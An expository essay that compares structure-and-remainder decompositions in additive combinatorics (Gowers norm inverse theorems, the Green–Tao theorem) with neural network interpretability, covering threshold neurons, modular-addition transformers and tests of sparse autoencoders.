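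*An inverse theorem for the Gowers Uˢ⁺¹[N]-norm* (Green, Tao and Ziegler, 2010) proves the result for every s. If a function on the numbers 1 to N has values between −1 and 1 and a Uˢ⁺¹ norm of at least η, it correlates with an s-step nilsequence, where s limits how far the order of moves can matter. The bound on the nilsequence's complexity and the guaranteed correlation depend only on s and η, not on N. The converse also holds, so these nilsequences are exactly the right structured class for the norm.

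Gowers's earlier "local" theorem lacked a converse, because the correlations it found with polynomial waves on many short progressions don't guarantee a large norm. *Quasipolynomial bounds on the inverse theorem for the Gowers Uˢ⁺¹[N]-norm* (Leng, Sah and Sawhney, 2024) gives an example: the numbers up to N are divided into blocks of length √N, and a coin toss decides whether to keep or discard each block. Every block has an obvious pattern, yet with high probability the set has a very small Gowers norm once its average is subtracted. Finding a pattern in every small region therefore doesn't show that the patterns affect the global count.

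The extreme case, where the Uˢ norm is exactly 1, illustrates how mathematicians prove inverse theorems. The function is then a wave whose phase vanishes after s rounds of differences, and one can rebuild that phase as a polynomial by undoing the differences. When the norm is merely at least η, for many shifts h the comparison Δₕf correlates with a simpler structured function. The hard part is showing that these simpler functions vary regularly enough with h to fit together. Tao describes the U³ case, where the frequencies of the simpler waves depend almost linearly on h, and "integrating" that dependence produces a quadratic object.

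The 2010 proof gave no usable figure for the correlation. Ben Green called finding one "perhaps the biggest open question in the subject." Freddie Manners obtained the first general bound in 2018, with a guaranteed correlation of 1/exp(exp(η^(−C))) for some constant C. Leng and colleagues improved this to a quasipolynomial bound, 1/exp((log 1/η)^C). The values of C are unspecified and differ between the two, but if both were 2, then at η = 0.1 Manners's bound would be 1 divided by a number with about 10⁴³ digits, and the newer bound would be 0.005.

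Similar progress followed for strings of n digits modulo a prime p, where ordinary polynomial waves suffice if p is large enough. Milićević (2026), in *A quasipolynomial inverse theorem for the Uᵏ(Fₚⁿ) norm in the high characteristic*, proved a quasipolynomial bound for every k up to p. An earlier version of the central step, by Gowers and Milićević, involved more than k! repeated exponentials. For U³ in this setting, Gowers, Green, Manners and Tao have a bound that is a power of η. *Another proof of the U⁴(Fₚⁿ)-inverse theorem* (2026) gives a shorter argument for U⁴, with weaker bounds than Milićević's. *General inverse theory for the U⁴ norm* (2026), also by Milićević, extends quantitative results to all finite commutative groups.

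### Long progressions in the primes

Green and Tao's theorem on arithmetic progressions in the primes, announced in 2004, shows that a split can be useful even when nobody can describe the structured part exactly. Szemerédi's theorem does not apply directly to the primes, because their density up to N is about 1/log N, which tends to zero. Better bounds are still too weak to cover the primes for progressions of five or more terms. Leng, Sah and Sawhney used their inverse theorem to show that a set without k-term progressions has density at most about exp(−(log log N)^c) for some c below 1, but the density of the primes is smaller, at about exp(−log log N).

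Green and Tao, in *The primes contain arbitrarily long arithmetic progressions*, compare the primes with a better-behaved set that contains most of them. To remove the bias towards odd numbers and similar effects of divisibility by small primes, they let W be the product of the small primes and study the numbers n for which Wn + 1 is prime. They then give each remaining prime a weight of about log N to compensate for its rarity. Finally, they construct a second weight, ν, concentrated on "almost primes", numbers with few prime factors. Up to a constant, ν is at least as large as the prime weight everywhere, and its average is close to 1.

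Green and Tao use estimates by Daniel Goldston and Cem Yıldırım to prove that ν is pseudorandom. Proving the same for the primes themselves would be about as hard as the Hardy–Littlewood prime tuples conjecture, a precise prediction of how often patterns such as twin primes occur. Green and Tao don't need that proof, because their argument only requires the primes to make up a positive fraction of a pseudorandom set.

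The main step splits the prime weight into a function bounded by a constant, a function with a tiny Gowers norm, and a negligible error. The earlier negligibility results do not apply because the prime weight is unbounded. Green and Tao therefore prove, for functions lying below ν, that the part with the tiny Gowers norm hardly affects the number of progressions. The bounded part has a positive average, so it contains many progressions by Szemerédi's theorem. It follows that, for each k, the primes up to N contain at least γN²/(log N)ᵏ progressions of k terms, where γ is a small positive number that depends on k.

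*The Green-Tao theorem* (Conlon, Fox and Zhao, 2014) gives a simplified proof with the same two components. A dense model theorem replaces the sparse set with a bounded function, and a counting lemma shows that the two have almost the same number of progressions after rescaling. The paper also explains why sparse objects need stricter tests. A dense graph with the number of four-cycles expected of a random graph must also have the expected number of triangles, but a sparse graph may not. The proof for three-term progressions therefore also requires the expected count of a larger pattern, made by duplicating every vertex of a triangle.

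Green and Tao called a function structured, roughly speaking, if it had almost no correlation with any pseudorandom function, rather than using an explicit list of structured objects. *New Proofs of the Green-Tao-Ziegler Dense Model Theorem* (Reingold, Trevisan and colleagues, 2008) similarly describes the discarded part as "indistinguishable from zero", and takes its own proof from ideas in computational complexity. This definition is enough to prove that progressions exist, but an exact count needs an inverse theorem. The inverse theorem of Green and colleagues, together with earlier results, gives the correct count for progressions of every length in the primes. It does not cover twin primes, because Gowers norms do not control patterns of that kind.

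### Four conditions for ignoring a remainder

These examples suggest four conditions that together justify calling a remainder noise.

1. We fix the structured class in advance and limit it, so that it does not include everything.
2. The structured part uses only a few members of the class.
3. An inverse theorem holds, so that a remainder which fails the pseudorandomness test must correlate with something we can name.
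4. A negligibility result shows that a remainder which passes the test hardly changes the quantity we care about.

It may be possible to drop the remainder for one stated purpose without an explicit inverse theorem, as Green and Tao did. But a claim to have found all the relevant structure requires one, because only an inverse theorem rules out unexpected kinds of structure.

To treat part of a neural network's activation as noise in this stronger sense, a researcher has to make a matching assumption for each condition.

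| Condition | Three-term progressions | Premise about a network |
|---|---|---|
| Class fixed in advance | The waves on a clock with M hours | Features are directions, and a dictionary lists them |
| Few pieces | With δ = 0.3, at most 3,000 waves have coefficients of 0.01 or more, however large M is | A few dozen features account for each activation |
| Inverse theorem | A U² norm of η forces a wave with coefficient at least η² | Anything important left in the remainder would show up as a feature that researchers can identify |
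| Negligibility result | Dropping the remainder changes the count by at most cδ | Deleting the remainder hardly changes the behaviour under study |

A sparse autoencoder learns its dictionary from the activations the dictionary is supposed to explain, whereas mathematicians know the waves before they look at the set. Researchers can partly address this problem by learning the dictionary on one collection of text and testing it on another, but that doesn't show that directions are the right kind of object. A mathematician who allowed only quadratic waves would have classed Peluse's base-L function as pseudorandom, and a network may likewise contain structure that no short list of directions captures. Enlarging the class until it fits everything, as happens with unrestricted nilsequences, doesn't solve the problem either.

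The example of random directions showed that a split into few pieces is weak evidence for a dictionary. A combinatorialist splits one set once, whereas a network produces a new activation for every input, and each needs its own split. If every activation uses 50 features from a dictionary of 100,000, each description is short, but an account of the network's behaviour across many inputs may need most of the dictionary.

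Nobody has an inverse theorem for trained networks. The closest proposal is the no-coincidence principle, a conjecture that behaviour too unlikely to be chance always has a short, checkable explanation. Without an inverse theorem, a remainder that doesn't correlate with any known feature may still contain another kind of structure, just as a quadratic wave doesn't correlate with any linear wave. Guesses about what that structure is call for caution, because the obvious guess for U³ was wrong even though the definitions were exact and the formulas simple.

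The easiest premise to test is that the remainder is negligible, because researchers can delete it and see whether the output changes. The result applies only to the behaviour and inputs they tried. Extending it to others needs an argument, and the argument for progressions doesn't carry over easily. A progression count is an average of products, so one can replace the factors one at a time and add up the errors. In a network, errors pass through many nonlinear layers, and the standard worst-case bounds on their growth multiply from layer to layer. Averages can also hide rare failures. If deleting the remainder changes a model's refusal rate by 0.003, it may have changed the decision on 3,000 of every million requests, and those could include the most dangerous ones.

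## A threshold neuron and a modular addition network, where the split works

Splitting a network's computation into structure and noise works in two simple cases. For a single threshold neuron with random inputs, a theorem shows when we can ignore the small weights. For small networks that do modular addition, researchers had a suitable structured class in advance and could check the result on every possible input.

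### One neuron with random inputs

A threshold neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results, and outputs +1 if the total is at least some threshold θ and −1 otherwise. Suppose each input is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. Three of the weights are 8, 4 and 2, another hundred are all 0.1, and θ is 0.

We can call the three large weights the head and the hundred small ones the tail. The head's sum is equally likely to be −14, −10, −6, −2, 2, 6, 10 or 14. The tail's sum is close to Gaussian, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.1²) = 1. In practice, the tail can reverse the output only when the head sums to 2 or −2, which happens a quarter of the time. Even then, the tail's sum must be at least two standard deviations in the opposite direction, which has a probability of about 2.3%. A rule that reads only the head's 3 of the 103 inputs therefore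 gives the same output as the neuron about 99.4% of the time.

If we raise θ to 2 and keep the same weights, the tail decides the output whenever the head sums to 2, which happens on one input in eight. Ignoring the tail then gives the wrong answer on nearly 6% of inputs, about ten times as many as before.

How much we need to know about the tail also depends on whether we want to predict individual outputs or their average. With θ = 2, the neuron outputs +1 on 44.2% of inputs. Deleting the tail changes this to 50%, but replacing the tail's sum with a fresh Gaussian random number gives 43.8%. So to estimate the average, we need to know only the tail's standard deviation, but this doesn't help us predict the output on a particular input whose head sums to 2.

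### The critical index

Rocco Servedio introduced a general way to find where the head ends in 2007, while showing that small whole-number weights can approximate any threshold neuron. *Improved Approximation of Linear Threshold Functions* (2009) later used it to sharpen his result. The version in *Bounded Independence Fools Halfspaces* (Diakonikolas, Gopalan and colleagues, 2009) orders the weights from largest to smallest in size and defines σᵢ as the square root of the sum of the squares of the i-th weight and all later ones. For a tolerance τ, the critical index is the first i at which

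|wᵢ| ≤ τσᵢ.

From that point on, no weight exceeds a fraction τ of the length of the vector of remaining weights. In the example, the ratios |wᵢ|/σᵢ are 0.87, 0.87 and 0.89 for the three large weights and 0.1 for the next weight. With τ = 0.1, the critical index is therefore 4, and the head is the first three weights.

A tail that passes this test is called regular. A quantitative form of the central limit theorem then implies that the probability of its sum lying in any given interval is within 2τ of the Gaussian value. For the hundred small weights, this bound is 0.2, and the largest actual error is about 0.08.

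Some neurons reach the critical index late or never. Each weight before it satisfies wᵢ² > τ²σᵢ², so removing that weight multiplies the remaining squared length by less than 1 − τ². The weights must therefore shrink quickly, by an energy argument like the one behind the weak structure theorem. For example, the weights 1, 1/2, 1/4, ... never reach the critical index at τ = 0.1. The weights after the first ten sum to less than 1/512, while the possible sums of the first ten are 2/512 apart. For any threshold θ, at most one of the 1,024 settings of the first ten inputs leaves the output undecided, so no θ can make this tail important in the way θ = 2 did for the regular tail.

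*Fooling functions of halfspaces under product distributions* (2010) states the general result for halfspaces, the functions that threshold neurons compute. Every halfspace has a head whose size depends on the accuracy we want but not on the number of inputs. Once we set the head's inputs at random, the remaining function is close either to a constant or to a neuron with a regular tail.

All four conditions for ignoring a remainder have a counterpart here, and the inverse theorem is almost trivial because a tail that fails the test must contain a large weight. But the proof by Diakonikolas and colleagues only guarantees a head of at most 8(log₂(10/ε))²/ε² inputs for an error of order ε, or about 35,000 at ε = 0.1. That bound is too large to be useful for a neuron with 103 inputs, for which a direct calculation showed that a head of three was enough.

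### Why real activations break the theorem

*Fooling functions of halfspaces under product distributions* extends the theorem to independent inputs with values other than +1 and −1, as long as very large values are rare enough. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that the neuron's average output barely changes when full independence is replaced by independence within every group of k inputs, where k is roughly 1/ε² times a logarithmic factor.

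Weak correlations between many pairs of tail inputs are enough to break it, though. If every pair in the example had a correlation of 0.1, the variance of the tail's sum would rise from 1 to 10.9 and its standard deviation to 3.3. If the sum stayed roughly Gaussian, the head would fix the output on only about 92% of inputs at θ = 0.

A neuron's inputs in a trained network come from other neurons that all respond to the same data, so we should expect the inputs to be correlated, and the correlations can be far stronger than 0.1. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) studied networks that do clock arithmetic and grouped their neurons by frequency. In most of the network designs, two numbers accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the signals entering a whole group.

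Even when the inputs are independent, pooling the heads of all the neurons in a layer can fail, because fixing the inputs in one neuron's head can make another neuron's tail irregular. If we fix 96 of the hundred small inputs in the example, the weight on each of the remaining four is half the length of the remaining weight vector, so the tail is no longer regular. *Fooling functions of halfspaces under product distributions* avoids this problem by choosing the head more carefully, but it still assumes independence.

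### A network that adds on a clock

The 2025 study uses a type of network that researchers have analysed more thoroughly than almost any other. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the design behind most language models, on modular addition. Given two whole numbers a and b from 0 to 112, it had to output the remainder when a + b is divided by 113. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorised those answers but failed on the other pairs until about 10,000 passes through the data, when it quite suddenly learned to answer them too. This delayed improvement on unseen examples is called grokking.

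To find out what the network had learned, Nanda and colleagues looked at its embedding, the table that gives a vector for each number from 0 to 112. Each column is a function on the clock, so they could write it as a sum of waves. There are 56 nonzero frequencies (counting k and 113 − k as one), and a table of random numbers would use all of them about equally. The trained embedding had significant components at only six, and the later layers mainly used five of these: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

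For each key frequency k, the embedding stores cos(2πka/113) and sin(2πka/113), which give the position of a on a circle. Later layers combine the positions of a and b into that of a + b, and then give every possible answer c the score

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113).

The correct answer scores 1, the highest possible score, at each frequency. One frequency is not enough to separate it clearly from wrong answers, since at k = 14 an answer that is wrong by 8 hours scores 0.998. At k = 35 that answer scores −0.990. Adding the two scores gives 2 for the correct answer and 0.008 for the wrong one.

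Nanda and colleagues then deleted parts of the computation and measured the loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the network gives the correct answer. A perfect network has a loss of 0, and one that gives all 113 answers equal probability has a loss of 4.7.

| Change to the trained network | Loss on unseen questions |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the final scores | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
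| Keep only the ten key directions in the neuron activations | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove only those ten directions | 5.27 |

The ten directions are a sine and a cosine for each key frequency. Removing them made the network do worse than uniform guessing, while keeping only them slightly improved its performance. Four more networks, trained from other random starting weights, had three or four key frequencies each. Keeping only those frequencies reduced the loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁷ to about 6 × 10⁻⁸, and removing them raised it to between 6.5 and 11.

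The improvement doesn't matter in practice, because the original loss was already almost zero. The contrast between the two kinds of deletion is much stronger evidence. The team also measured the loss on every question outside the training set, so they didn't have to extrapolate to untested inputs.

During training, the part of the network at the key frequencies began to generalise much earlier than the whole network did. Until the whole network generalised, the remainder held memorised answers to the training questions, which Nanda and colleagues expected to be spread thinly over many frequencies. These answers were noise in the sense that deleting them would have improved the network's performance on new questions, but they helped with the training questions. Weight decay, a training rule that steadily shrinks all the weights, later removed them.

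### Why the waves were available in advance

Waves suit this task because they turn addition into multiplication. With e(t) standing for the point on the unit circle after t turns, as before,

e(k(a + b)/113) = e(ka/113) × e(kb/113).

Anyone who knew the task was addition on a 113-hour clock could have listed these waves before training began. The list is also complete, so any structure in the embedding has to show up at some frequency, and a good fit by waves isn't evidence in itself. The evidence is that five frequencies were enough and that the network failed without them.

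Whether a network uses only a few frequencies depends on its design. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, found that networks with one hidden layer and no learned embedding use every available frequency, about n/2 on a clock with n hours. If the network has a learned embedding or more layers, the number grows only like log n. They could not explain this difference, but they proved that a few frequencies can be enough, even when chosen at random. With four random frequencies on a 113-hour clock, the right answer scores 4 and has at least an even chance of beating every wrong answer by at least 0.4.

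The same approach extends to some related tasks. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports the same patterns in networks that add on several clocks at once, with one frequency for each clock. According to *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024), exact analysis is harder for other kinds of clock arithmetic because some operations have no known algorithm to look for.

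Knowing the task may not be enough to identify the structured class either. McCracken and colleagues recount a dispute over networks that learn to combine permutations (reorderings of a list). One team explained the networks with representations, the natural generalisation of waves. Another team took apart networks trained under identical conditions and found that they sorted permutations into cosets, equal-sized blocks that partition the whole set. Although waves were an easy guess for addition, extending that guess to permutations was apparently a mistake.

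### The nonlinear layer as numerical integration

Nanda and colleagues showed which waves mattered, but they did not explain how the neurons turned separate waves in a and b into waves in a + b. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, answered this for a simpler transformer that adds on a 59-hour clock and always gives equal attention to a and b. Write ω for 2πk/59. Averaging the embeddings of a and b gives

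½(cos ωa + cos ωb) = cos(ω(a − b)/2) × cos(ω(a + b)/2).

The second factor depends on a + b, but at half the frequency the network needs. The neurons have to double it.

Each neuron responds mainly to one frequency, with its own phase φ, and replaces negative values with zero, an operation called ReLU. It then adds its output to the score of each answer c, multiplied by cos(ωc + 2φ). Yip and colleagues noticed that the phase going out was almost exactly twice the phase coming in, and that the phases were spread fairly evenly round the circle. Leaving aside the factor that depends on a − b, the sum over neurons then approximates an integral:

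∫ ReLU(cos(ω(a + b)/2 + φ)) × cos(ωc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(ω(a + b − c)),

taken over one full turn of φ. The right-hand side is the score the network needs. Each neuron contributes one rectangle to the area under the curve, as in the method for estimating areas taught at school.

For the four key frequencies, the difference between the sum and the integral was between 3% and 5% of the integral's typical size. Yip and colleagues also derived a bound on this difference from the weights alone, without running the network on every input, as one does in a proof about its behaviour. That bound was much looser, at 48% to 70%, because they had no efficient way to account for errors that partly cancel when a rectangle that is too large sits next to one that is too small.

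When they repeated the analysis on 151 networks, the explanation fit many of them well, but not all. In 100 of the networks, every neuron had the same main frequency coming in and going out. Within those 100, the measured errors were below 10% in 82% of the cases they checked.

### Errors that turned out to be structured

In the network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely, the main frequency explained more than 96% of the variation in the signal entering most neurons. The remaining few per cent could be mistaken for noise. The integral predicts final scores that shrink by the factor |cos(ω(a − b)/2)|, which is nearly zero for some questions. At k = 12, for example, it is 0.03 when a and b are 27 hours apart. The actual scores did not shrink like this. A formula without the factor explained 98% of their variation, compared with 86% for the formula with it.

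The small leftover waves resolved the puzzle. In almost every neuron, the second-largest frequency was exactly double the main one, and its phase was about double the main phase plus half a turn. Following these waves through the same integral gives an extra contribution proportional to

−cos(ω(a − b)) × cos(ω(a + b − c)).

When a and b are 27 hours apart, the first factor is +0.999, so the extra term supports the correct answer where the main term is weakest. The pattern held in about 84% of neurons across the other networks. The third-largest frequency followed a similar rule in one special case, and the fourth-largest showed no pattern.

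In terms of the structure theorems, the threshold ε in the first description was too high, so the remainder was still correlated with members of the structured class. Because the list of waves was complete, the researchers knew which ones to check. This problem may matter less in wider networks, where McCracken and colleagues found that secondary frequencies are rarer.

A different kind of unwanted signal appears in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which analyses a two-layer network on a 23-hour clock. For mathematical convenience the analysis replaces ReLU with squaring. The team justified this by making the swap in a trained network, which still answered every question correctly. With ω now 2π/23 times the neuron's frequency, a neuron with phase φ then contributes to the score of answer j an amount proportional to

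cos²(ω(x − y)/2) × [cos(ω(x + y − j)) + 2cos(ωj + 2φ) + cos(ω(x + y + j) + 4φ)],

where x and y are the numbers to be added. Only the first term in the square brackets helps. The other two make up five-sixths of the bracket's average squared size, and He and colleagues call them noise.

These terms are deterministic, and they vanish from the total only because of how the phases are arranged. The useful term does not contain φ, so it is the same for every neuron with that frequency. The others depend on 2φ and 4φ and cancel when the phases are evenly spread. Three equally strong neurons with phases of 0°, 60° and 120° are enough to cancel them exactly. In the trained network, He and colleagues found that the relevant averages over each group of neurons were close to zero.

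Random phases would also work in a wide enough layer. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves, for a similar design that uses ReLU, that choosing each neuron's phases independently at random makes the probability of a correct answer tend to 1 as the number of neurons grows. The threshold theorem instead applied independence to random inputs, with the weights fixed. A trained network's phases are also fixed, so we have to measure whether they cancel.

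Even perfect cancellation leaves an error, because of the factor cos²(ω(x − y)/2). Multiplied by the useful term, it gives

½cos(ω(x + y − j)) + ¼cos(ω(2x − j)) + ¼cos(ω(2y − j)).

Summed over all frequencies, this produces a peak at the right answer and false peaks half as high at 2x and 2y. For 3 + 10 on the 23-hour clock, the scores are proportional to 10.5 for 13 (the correct answer), 4.75 for 6 and 20, and −1 for everything else. The false peaks do no harm as long as the network only has to choose the highest score, but they fully explain which wrong answers score highest.

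### One algorithm in many networks

Researchers had earlier divided these networks into two types. "Clock" networks, such as the one Nanda and colleagues described, were thought to add angles directly, while "pizza" networks, such as those Yip and colleagues studied, averaged positions on the circle. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues examined published examples of both types and found nearly identical geometry in the signals entering the neurons. They conclude that the clock method, though possible, does not arise in practice. If so, the deletion tests of 2023 found the right waves but did not show how the network combined them.

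McCracken and colleagues describe the common method as an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders after several divisions. Each frequency narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and the right answer is the one that appears in every set. They found this pattern in transformers and simpler networks with one to four layers. When they replaced every neuron's input in the simpler networks with a sum of fitted waves, the networks still got every answer right.

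The method also works when training changes a lot. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues, 2026) compared many training rules on a 31-hour clock. Every rule that led to grokking produced the same wave-based algorithm, but the number of neurons that carried it out varied widely. Standard training used the equivalent of about 154 of the 256 neurons in the first hidden layer and left about 84 nearly unused. Making the training signal equally strong for every neuron raised the 154 to 254. For both networks, a fitted formula made of waves correctly answered every question held back from training.

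We can ignore the nearly unused neurons for addition, but they helped when Sager and colleagues retrained the networks to subtract. The concentrated networks learned subtraction about twice as fast as the others, largely by using those neurons.

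## Whether sparse dictionaries find the structured part of activations

Researchers could write down the structured class for modular addition before they examined the network, but for a language model they have to search for one. They usually search with a sparse autoencoder, which learns a dictionary of directions from the activations. Anthropic (2023) adopted this method after concluding that the neuron, though the obvious unit, was not a natural unit for people to understand. By late 2026, some researchers were arguing that the field had given up on neurons too early.

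### How a sparse autoencoder splits an activation

Let x be an activation, a list of m numbers. The dictionary is a matrix D whose p columns are directions of length 1, with p often 16 to 64 times as large as m. The autoencoder computes

z = σ(Wᵀ(x − b₀) + b)

x̂ = Dz + b₀.

The first line is the encoder. It multiplies the activation by a matrix of learned weights W, after subtracting a constant b₀, and adds another constant b. The function σ then sets most of the results to zero, for example by keeping only the k largest (a design called TopK). This gives one coefficient for each direction. The second line adds up the directions in those proportions to get x̂, an approximation of x. Training adjusts W, D and the constants to minimise the average, over millions of activations, of

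‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + … + |z_p|).

The second term penalises large coefficients and so pushes many of them to zero. TopK doesn't need it.

Sparse dictionaries and the weak structure theorem both give a combination of a few members of an oversized class, plus a remainder, but their procedures differ at nearly every step.

| | Greedy split | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Structured class | Fixed before the split | Learned from the activations |
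| Choice of pieces | One at a time, by overlap with the current remainder | All at once, in one pass through the encoder |
| Coefficients | Projections of the remainder | Outputs of the encoder |
| Stopping rule | No member of the class overlaps the remainder by more than ε | A limit or penalty on the pieces used |
| Guarantee | Small overlaps with the whole class, for every vector | None for a single activation, since training minimises an average |

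Low error limits the remainder's overlap with any direction, but only weakly, because the remainder's inner product with a unit vector can't exceed its length but can equal it. A good dictionary might explain 85% of the variance, which means that, on average, the remainder's squared length is 15% of the activations' squared distance from their mean. If that distance is 1, the remainder's length is about √0.15 ≈ 0.39, and its overlap with a dictionary direction could be that large.

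Training removes one kind of correlation. If the remainder tended to lie to one side of a direction whenever that direction was active, tilting the direction would reduce the average error, so a fully trained dictionary should leave no such tendency. But correlations of opposite sign on different inputs can survive training because they cancel in the average.

Choosing all the pieces at once also causes errors when directions overlap. In the earlier example, f = 0.5v + 0.5w with v = (1, 0) and w = (0.6, 0.8). Suppose the encoder measures f's inner product with each direction. Both inner products are 0.8, so the approximation is 0.8v + 0.8w, which overshoots and leaves an error of length 0.54. The greedy loop leaves an error of length 0.24 after two steps, because it subtracts the first piece before measuring the second. An encoder can learn weights that correct for one overlapping pair, but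 not for every combination of tens of thousands of directions in a space of a few thousand dimensions.

### Running the greedy algorithm as the encoder

Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* that one-pass encoders have recovery guarantees only for dictionaries whose directions are nearly perpendicular. Their alternative, the matching pursuit autoencoder, uses the greedy loop as its encoder. The remainder starts as x − b₀. Each step picks the dictionary direction that has the largest inner product with the remainder, then subtracts the remainder's projection onto that direction. The loop stops after a set number of steps. Training still adjusts the dictionary to reduce the average squared error, so the class is learned.

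After each step, the remainder is perpendicular to the direction just used, but not necessarily to earlier ones. In the example, the final remainder is perpendicular to w but has an inner product of −0.19 with v. The orthogonal version of the loop would make the remainder perpendicular to every direction used so far. The companion paper, *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), reports that in practice the remainder is often nearly perpendicular to all of them even without this change.

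Costa and colleagues prove that the remainder converges to the part of the activation that no combination of dictionary elements can reproduce. If the dictionary spans the space, that part is zero, so everything ends up in the structured part if the loop runs long enough, and the size of the remainder depends on when we stop. Stopping at a threshold ε instead of after a fixed number of steps would restore the weak theorem's guarantee if the loop compared inner products by absolute value. The published algorithm compares signed values, so it can miss a direction with a large negative overlap.

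*From Flat to Hierarchical* tested a matching pursuit autoencoder on artificial data with 20 known features arranged as a tree, in which three of the 11 parent features had three children each. Two standard autoencoders tended to merge the children with their parents. A third, designed for hierarchies, kept the levels apart but made siblings look negatively related. The matching pursuit version recovered both the parent-child and sibling relationships as long as siblings did not overlap too much. On four image models, it explained more of the variance than the standard designs with the same number of directions. The directions in its dictionaries overlapped more overall, but those it selected for any given input overlapped less.

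These results are good evidence for the "few pieces" condition, but weaker evidence that the network itself uses these pieces, except in the artificial data, where the team knew the correct pieces. The paper presents the method as suited to hierarchical features, not as a generally better autoencoder.

### Recovering features that researchers planted

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with known features in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each artificial activation from about 20 of them. They gave the autoencoders every advantage they could, including a dictionary of exactly the right size and the correct average number of active features.

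In the more realistic version, some features appeared once in 16 activations and others once in 300,000. Three of the four autoencoder designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features, while TopK recovered 43%, even though all four explained about 71% of the variance.

The recovered features were almost all common ones, which helps explain the high score. Under the frequencies Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all appearances, and the most common 43% account for nearly 99%. Learning the rest would do little to reduce the average error that an autoencoder is trained to minimise. A researcher looking for a rare feature, such as one that marks one kind of dangerous request, might therefore not find it even in a dictionary with excellent scores.

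Rarity doesn't explain all the missed features. When the team made all the features equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, but BatchTopK, a variant that sets its limit across a batch of activations, recovered three out of 3,200.

The test may be harsher than the real case in one respect, because it has one active feature for every five dimensions, whereas the team's dictionaries for a real language model used about one for every 14. But Korznikov and colleagues argue that real features are correlated, which should make them harder to recover. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) found in a smaller artificial test that a basic autoencoder recovered the true features almost perfectly if the sparsity penalty was in the right range. So autoencoders can find planted features, but we can't tell from a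 low reconstruction error whether they have.

### Dictionaries with random parts

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary dictionaries with versions that had some parts fixed at random values or kept close to them. They used 2,304-dimensional activations from the middle of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, and dictionaries with 73,728 directions. One restricted version fixed its directions at random values and trained only the encoder. Another trained the directions but kept each one at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point. A third fixed the encoder's weights at random values, so training could change the directions and the activation thresholds but not the patterns the encoder detected.

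They scored each dictionary in several ways. For interpretability, one language model described what seemed to activate a direction, and another used the description to guess which of 100 passages would activate it. For probing, they picked the single direction that best matched a concept, such as positive sentiment, and measured how accurately it identified that concept. For editing, they replaced coefficients, such as those for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", and checked whether the model then placed Paris in Japan without changing its other attributes.

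The partly random dictionaries scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. The other BatchTopK results, averaged over three training runs, were as follows.

| Dictionary | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near random values | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random values | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
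| Encoder weights fixed at random values | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The near-ties in probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing (0.73 against 0.72) come from different handicapped versions, and no single version matches the trained dictionary on every measure. Across several models, layers and designs, the trained dictionaries were significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

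Training can also change a "near random" direction more than the label may suggest. A minimum cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point lets a direction turn by up to 37 degrees. In 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically overlaps a given feature by about 0.02, but a turn of that size can raise the overlap to 0.6. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any random starting point having a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with a given feature is below 10⁻³¹⁵. That rules out a close match, but an overlap of 0.6 may be enough for an editing test. Tightening the limit to 0.95 reduced the editing score to 0.68 and still allowed an overlap of up to 0.31.

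With fixed random directions, a cleaner test, the editing score fell well below the trained dictionary's. The probing score hardly fell, but probing depends mostly on when a direction is active, which this version could still learn. Among 73,728 candidates, some will also match almost any broad concept by luck. Even with the random encoder, about 30% of directions were easy to describe, scoring above 0.7 for interpretability. A high score on these tests is therefore poor evidence for a dictionary unless the researcher also reports a random dictionary's score.

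### Dictionaries trained on random networks

A dictionary might also describe real structure that the network never learned. Heap and colleagues tested this by training ordinary autoencoders on networks with random weights. They compared each trained Pythia language model, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, with versions with randomised weights and with the same model before training. As a control, they fed the trained model fresh random numbers in place of each word's usual vector.

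In the largest model, the interpretability scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The random networks couldn't do anything useful with language, yet an automated explainer could describe their "features" about as well as those of the trained networks.

Part of the explanation is that text is already structured, and random layers don't destroy the structure. Suppose an input is a sparse combination of features, x = Fc, where the columns of F are the feature directions and c is a list of coefficients that are mostly zero. Multiplying by any weight matrix W gives

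Wx = (WF)c.

The random layer changes the directions but keeps the same sparse coefficients. A direction that was active only for the word "Monday" has a counterpart after the layer that is also active only for "Monday" and is just as easy to describe. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random nonlinear layers can make activations look sparser than their inputs, so some of the apparent structure may come from the network's design.

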